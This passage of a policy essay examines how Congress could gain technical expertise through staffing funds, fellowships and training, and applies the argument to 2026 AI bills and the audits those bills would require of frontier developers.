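In March 2020 Manley proposed that Congress finance a "STEM Staffing Fund" to help its offices and committees recruit and keep technical staff. She argued that the fund would encourage offices to look for such people and show scientists that Congress valued them.

The main difference from a fellowship is that Congress would control the money. It could pay for permanent jobs without waiting for a foundation to renew a grant or a nonprofit to choose the candidates. Offices could spend the money only on technical staff, unlike a larger general budget, which they can spend on other needs.

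Manley called the investment modest but did not give an amount or say who would qualify. The cost would depend heavily on the program's scale. Funding the 67 AAAS fellows that offices wanted but could not get would cost about $6.5 million a year, before benefits, at TechCongress's current rate for experienced fellows. Paying a technologist $150,000 in each of the 535 members' offices would cost about $80 million. The first sum is close to what the House proposed for OTA in 2019, and the second is about a tenth of GAO's budget.

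Outside funders still support TechCongress. The Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists two grants of $450,000, one in 2023 over 36 months and one in 2026 over 40 months. Experienced fellows receive $96,720 a year, according to TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*. At that rate, the 2026 grant would cover the stipends of only one or two experienced fellows at a time.

TechCongress has grown from about ten fellows a year at the time of Miesen and Manley's 2019 report to 16 who arrived in January 2026. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists placements for 15 of them. Only ten went to the personal offices of Congress's 535 members, and five went to committees. At least nine of the 15 work on artificial intelligence.

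AAAS has a much larger programme, but in 2019 it placed only 33 of its more than 250 fellows in Congress, about one in eight. It now runs its fellowships with 20 staff and more than $16 million, according to AAAS's *Who We Are*. For 2026–27 it added a group of fellows who will work on AI in Congress, and placements in nonprofits, think tanks and companies, according to Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025).

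The newer Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. Its early funding came largely from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker backed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

Critics say that such fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. An office might take a fellow's advice as neutral when the fellow hopes to return to a company the bill would affect, or when the programme's funder has views on how Congress should regulate AI. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that he nevertheless sees privately funded fellowships as broadly positive, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. He also asked why Congress relies on the private sector for experts it could hire itself.

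Both points are reasonable. Cannon could challenge the lobbyist partly because of what he had learned at Microsoft, and a rule against industry experience would exclude many of the people who know most about new technology. The risk is greater when fellows work on rules that apply to their former employers or funders. Offices could reduce this risk by checking for such conflicts before assigning work. Manley's fund would remove the influence of outside funders, but a technologist on the public payroll could still hope for a job in industry.

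### The 2020 report on careers in Congress

In November 2020, Miesen and Manley examined how Congress could attract more scientists and engineers. They suggested six ways to do it:

- Expand programmes that already work, such as the AAAS and TechCongress fellowships, or copy successful ones from the executive branch.
- Create a new institution to recruit technical experts and house them together, instead of adding them to personal offices.
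- Have universities prepare students for policy work and connect them with congressional internships.
- Create "tour of duty" jobs, in which a technologist works for Congress on a particular issue for a fixed time.
- Design a new fellowship that combines classes, a placement, training on the job and a mentor.
- Have a university or nonprofit vet candidates, so that offices can choose from a ready-made pool.

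Fellowships and tours of duty would bring people in fastest, but experts would still leave just as they became useful. A new institution could keep its staff longer, but it would lose much of the advantage of having an expert in each office. The vetted pool is probably the cheapest idea. It would help an office that has a vacancy and does not know where to find a good scientist, but not one that cannot afford the salary.

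In *How the U.S. Congress and STEM Experts Must Work Together*, Carter backed the first option and suggested finding new funders for existing fellowships. He also wanted universities to work with their own representatives on placements for students and postdoctoral researchers. Carter was a physicist at MIT when OTA asked him for technical analysis, and he said that work convinced him to use his training in public service. His career is an example of what a temporary assignment can lead to, though not a typical one.

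Most of the people Miesen and Manley consulted preferred experienced hires. They expected colleagues to find a senior scientist more credible and capable than a recent graduate. This preference makes the pay problem worse, because experienced technologists are the hardest for Congress to afford. It also limits how quickly universities can help, since students need years to gain that experience.

Eight of the 15 fellows TechCongress placed in 2026 are in its early-career programme and seven are in its senior one, which suggests that offices are more flexible than those interviews imply. But the offices did not have to pay for the fellows, so their choices show little about whom they would hire with their own money.

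Current and former staffers told Miesen and Manley that newcomers, even experienced scientists, must be able to explain technical subjects to non-scientists and accept that evidence is only one influence on a decision. A scientist who cannot keep working for a member after losing an argument on the evidence will not last long. Newcomers also need to be adaptable, respect what their colleagues know and develop some political judgement.

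The report noted that people can learn the legislative process quickly, but flexibility is harder to teach. Fellowship programmes therefore need to select for temperament as well as train. They also need to do much of the training before a placement begins, because staff in an office often have no time for seminars. Before their placements, TechCongress fellows attend an orientation where they practise writing memos, learn to plan a committee hearing, visit CRS and hear from former fellows about particular bills. Scientists whom an office hires directly may get none of this, and in 2019 Miesen and Manley suggested that CRS create a course for them.

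### The executive branch programmes Manley wanted to copy

Manley told appropriators to look to the executive branch for ideas. She named the Presidential Innovation Fellows, who spend a year on technology projects at federal agencies, and two teams, 18F and the US Digital Service, that helped agencies improve their digital services. The 2020 report added the Presidential Management Fellowship, which gave people with advanced degrees two-year government posts. Miesen and Manley thought it could be broadened to bring technical talent into Congress.

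Of the four, only the Presidential Innovation Fellows programme has survived in much the same form. In April 2026 the government announced 17 new fellows for ten agencies, according to Nextgov's *GSA announces latest cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* (2026). The Trump administration had by then eliminated 18F and renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service, after the cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency. President Trump ended the Presidential Management Fellows programme by executive order in February 2025.

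A new president closed or changed the programmes for political reasons, so they may still be good models. A programme that belonged to Congress would be safer from the White House, but Congress could still close it, as it did OTA.

The administration has since started its own program, the US Tech Force, which recruits mostly early-career technologists for two years. It had about 500 engineers at work by November 2026, against a goal of 1,000 for its first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). In May it had hired roughly 200 people but only ten had started work, a delay an Energy Department official blamed on lengthy onboarding. Congressional offices choose their own staff and can avoid some of these delays, but they would also have trouble keeping people after the two years. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent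 jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill that would help Tech Force members stay in government.

Agencies have lost many of the experts they might have lent to Congress. Between December 2024 and the end of 2025, 10,109 employees with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left the federal workforce, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Unraveling of Public Science*. Agencies with fewer scientists will probably be less willing to send them to Congress on detail. Some of those who left know how government works and might consider a job in Congress, but a congressional office would have to pay them from its own budget.

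## Briefing and training Congress on artificial intelligence

Congressional offices that cannot afford to hire a scientist depend on what outside experts send them. In the fourth recommendation of their 2019 report, Miesen and Manley asked those experts to make their material useful to Congress by keeping it short, timely, regular and tailored to the reader. TAPP tried to do this with a series of technology factsheets for policymakers, which the Shorenstein Center says Manley launched.

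Two of the 2020 factsheets cover artificial intelligence and deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images made with machine learning. Manley directed TAPP at the time, but neither sheet credits her as a writer. Researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Harvard wrote *Artificial Intelligence* (Santus, Christin and Jayaram, 2020), and researchers at Harvard and Columbia wrote *Deepfakes* (Davis, Wiggins and Donovan, 2020). Amritha Jayanti of Harvard edited both.

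### What the factsheets offer a staffer

The AI sheet begins with a definition, then sorts AI systems by the range of tasks they can do, how they learn and what they produce. It then covers products, existing law and public concerns such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and unemployment. It ends with questions for policymakers to ask about a particular system, such as whether a person can override it, what standard of performance it had to reach before going on sale, and whether someone could repurpose it to discriminate.

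These questions are probably the most useful part for a generalist staffer, who could ask a visiting company about them without knowing how a neural network works. Judging the answers is harder, because a company might say that it tests for bias and the staffer would still need to know whether the test was any good.

The deepfakes sheet explains the method that was most popular at the time. One neural network generates an image, and another scores how likely it is to be real, from zero to one. The generator uses the score to adjust itself, and the process repeats until the second network can't distinguish the forgery from a real image. A staffer who understands this can see why detection software is unlikely to solve the problem for good, since forgers can train their systems against a detector. Davis and colleagues also warn that detection always trails production, so some people will see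 a fake before a platform removes it.

They then ask policymakers how to label deepfakes for consumers and how to regulate them without violating the First Amendment, but do not give possible answers or the likely effects of each. Here TAPP did not follow Miesen and Manley's advice to include policy options.

The deepfakes sheet also mistakenly refers to a federal statute "prohibiting the creation or distribution of deepfakes". The defence law it then describes only required reports on foreign use of deepfakes and set up a prize for detecting them. A staffer who read only the first sentence might conclude that Congress had already banned deepfakes.

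The sheets are also not especially short. Including questions, the AI sheet is 15 pages and the deepfakes sheet is 12. In *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (2025), Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI, recommends a one-page brief, ideally delivered in person. The deepfakes sheet was at least timely, since it came out in the spring before a presidential election, while several bills on the subject were pending.

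It is unclear whether Congress used either sheet. The Shorenstein Center lists the series among Manley's achievements but does not name an office or bill that drew on it. Davis and colleagues cited a 2019 estimate that 96 per cent of deepfakes online were pornographic. In 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act banned posting intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, but it came five years after the sheet and is poor evidence that the sheet had any influence.

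### What Manley has said about AI

In her 2019 and 2020 work on Congress, Manley treated AI as one of several technologies that lawmakers needed to understand. Her main example of congressional failure was data privacy.

Manley now leads research on AI, media and democracy at the Shorenstein Center. In October 2026 the center published *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?*, which she wrote with four colleagues. It combines a survey of more than 5,000 American adults with data on web browsing and news coverage. In the survey, women were more likely than men to say they had never used AI. The desktop browsing data showed no significant difference in whether men and women had used it, so some of the gap may come from differences in what people report or in their use of AI on other devices.

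*Men Are Shaping the Future of AI* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes a press release in which Manley said the question now was "who gets to decide on the future of AI" and how much women would be involved. Her concern there was influence, while her work on Congress was mainly about its capacity to understand advice.

The two subjects overlap in the choice of experts. News articles in the Shorenstein Center sample cited men as AI experts 4.3 times as often as women, so an office that finds its experts through the press will hear from a narrow group. The survey also listed supposedly influential people in AI, some of whom did not exist. Yildirim reports that men were more likely to claim they recognised every name. The respondents were ordinary adults, but the result gives staffers reason not to treat confidence as a sign of expertise.

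Manley does not give her view of the risks from advanced AI in any of these statements. Santus and colleagues raised the "alignment problem", or how to make AI systems follow human values and goals, and asked whether people should try to build AI that surpasses human intelligence. Their sheet carries a notice that its views are solely the authors', so it would be wrong to attribute this passage to Manley just because she ran the project.

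### What Congress faced in 2026

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They wanted comments from industry, researchers and the public before formally introducing it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would block state laws on AI development for three years and require audits every six months of leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

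House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), although Trahan had helped write it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. As with data privacy, whether to override state laws is mostly a political question.

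On 23 July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from the draft, with Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits, report serious safety incidents and assess catastrophic risks. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

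Members also have to keep track of the states, where legislators introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, by Transformer's count. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group in Washington, told the publication that congressional staff often tell him their boss wants to do something on AI but has given them no other direction. Such an office has to decide which problem it wants to solve before a longer reading list would help its staff much.

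AI companies are willing to advise Congress. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while Google spent $16.5 million and Meta $26 million. These totals cover all their lobbying, so they overstate what Google and Meta spent lobbying on AI. But the combined $48.5 million is more than the $30 million a year that GAO's technology team would have cost at its planned size. Transformer argues that company-sponsored briefings fill the gap where Congress lacks technical knowledge.

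### Training the staff Congress already has

Training existing staff has a clear advantage over bringing in fellows because staff already know how Congress works and may stay after the course ends. Hammond's foundation runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, which teaches AI policy to mid-career staff from Congress and the administration. The foundation also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI holds an annual boot camp for congressional staff.

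According to Transformer, such programmes aim to teach people which questions to ask and which answers to distrust. This is close to what Manley calls absorptive capacity, but the descriptions of the foundation's programmes cover what staff attend, not what they learn. A good evaluation would test, some months later, whether participants could find the weak points in a company's claim about AI better than colleagues who had not attended. It should also disclose who paid for the course and who chose the speakers. Staff can learn a lot about an AI company's products by visiting it, but they also need to hear from people who disagree with the company.

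Fellows can also train their office colleagues. Wagstaff analysed bills for Kelly's office and taught its staff how to use AI. AAAS recruited Wagstaff as one of six AI specialists for a "rapid response" group in 2023, and Wagstaff flew to Washington 15 days after the interview. Outside groups can therefore find experts quickly when Congress suddenly becomes interested in a technology.

Members of Congress need briefings, as do their staff. Between September and December 2023, the Senate held nine private forums on AI, each with more than 20 experts from industry, universities, unions and elsewhere, compared with about three at a typical committee hearing. The forums exposed senators to a wide range of views and led to a bipartisan list of priorities, including more research money and rules for high-risk uses. But each expert gets little time in a crowded meeting, and someone in a senator's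 office still has to turn the priorities into law.

### How different kinds of help could improve one provision

The example below illustrates how Manley's argument could apply to AI, using the six-monthly audits in the draft Great American AI Act. Manley has not proposed this example. The times for GAO come from Persons's 2019 testimony, and the others are rough estimates.

| Who helps | How soon | What they could contribute |
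|---|---|---|
| A staffer in the member's office | Days | Find out who would choose and pay the auditors, and ask companies, safety groups and state officials what they would change |
| A technical fellow | Days to weeks | Check whether the bill covers models that a company uses internally before release, and whether auditors could do the required tests |
| GAO, with a one-page explainer | Weeks | Summarise how developers and outside evaluators test AI models now |
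| GAO or a revived OTA, with a full assessment | 12 to 18 months | Compare audit methods, estimate how many qualified auditors there are, and set out options for Congress |

The staffer's work would not be technical, but it would affect the provision more than one might expect. If developers could choose their own auditors and dismiss strict ones, better tests would not make the results trustworthy. The fellow would be most useful when a lobbyist said that a particular test was impossible or would reveal trade secrets.

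Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks after releasing the broader draft. In that time, a staffer and a fellow could have influenced the text, and a GAO explainer might have arrived. If Congress had requested a full assessment on the day the draft came out, the assessment would have arrived between June and December 2027, too late for this bill but useful for a second attempt or for the agency that had to write detailed audit rules.

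Writing a new bill takes a fellow much longer than checking someone else's. Wagstaff reached Washington at the end of August 2023 and worked on a bill for a national campaign to teach the public about AI. Kelly and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced it 11 months later. Wagstaff's expertise helped produce the bill, but the team still had to bargain over its cost. One office Wagstaff approached while looking for a Republican partner had asked whether the bill could cost nothing. In 2025, senators reintroduced a version without the national strategy or any funding.

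### When a study is out of date before it arrives

Developers audited every six months would go through two or three audits during a study of 12 to 18 months. Any account of what the best models can do would probably be out of date by the time Congress read it.

The TAPP sheets suggest which parts of an assessment would last. In 2020 Santus and colleagues wrote that current AI applications were each designed for a single task, such as playing chess or trading stocks. By 2026 people were using the same chatbot to write, program and answer medical questions. But it still makes sense to ask whether a person can override a system, or what standard it must meet before release. A long assessment of AI audits should therefore give more space to the independence and powers of auditors than to the abilities of particular models.

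An agency with permanent experts can also produce long studies faster, because it does not have to assemble a team after each new development. Germany kept its equivalent of OTA, and its parliament had a study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's launch, according to Transformer. The study's speed does not show that legislators made better laws as a result.

### Evidence that only the developers hold

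Technical expertise helps Congress less when the important evidence is inside a company. For example, a developer might let an outside evaluator study its internal data, then remove the most informative findings from the public report because they could help its rivals.

The developer might have a good reason, but congressional technologists with only the public version could not check how well the evidence supported the evaluator's conclusions, even if Congress hired ten more of them.

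Congress would need access to developers' evidence as well as expertise. It could require developers to show the evidence to independent auditors, or a committee could demand it and arrange for a few staff to read it in confidence. The staff would still need technical knowledge to ask for the right records and notice what was missing. The FRONTIER Act's audits would help with access, but how much Congress learned would depend on what the auditors could see and report.
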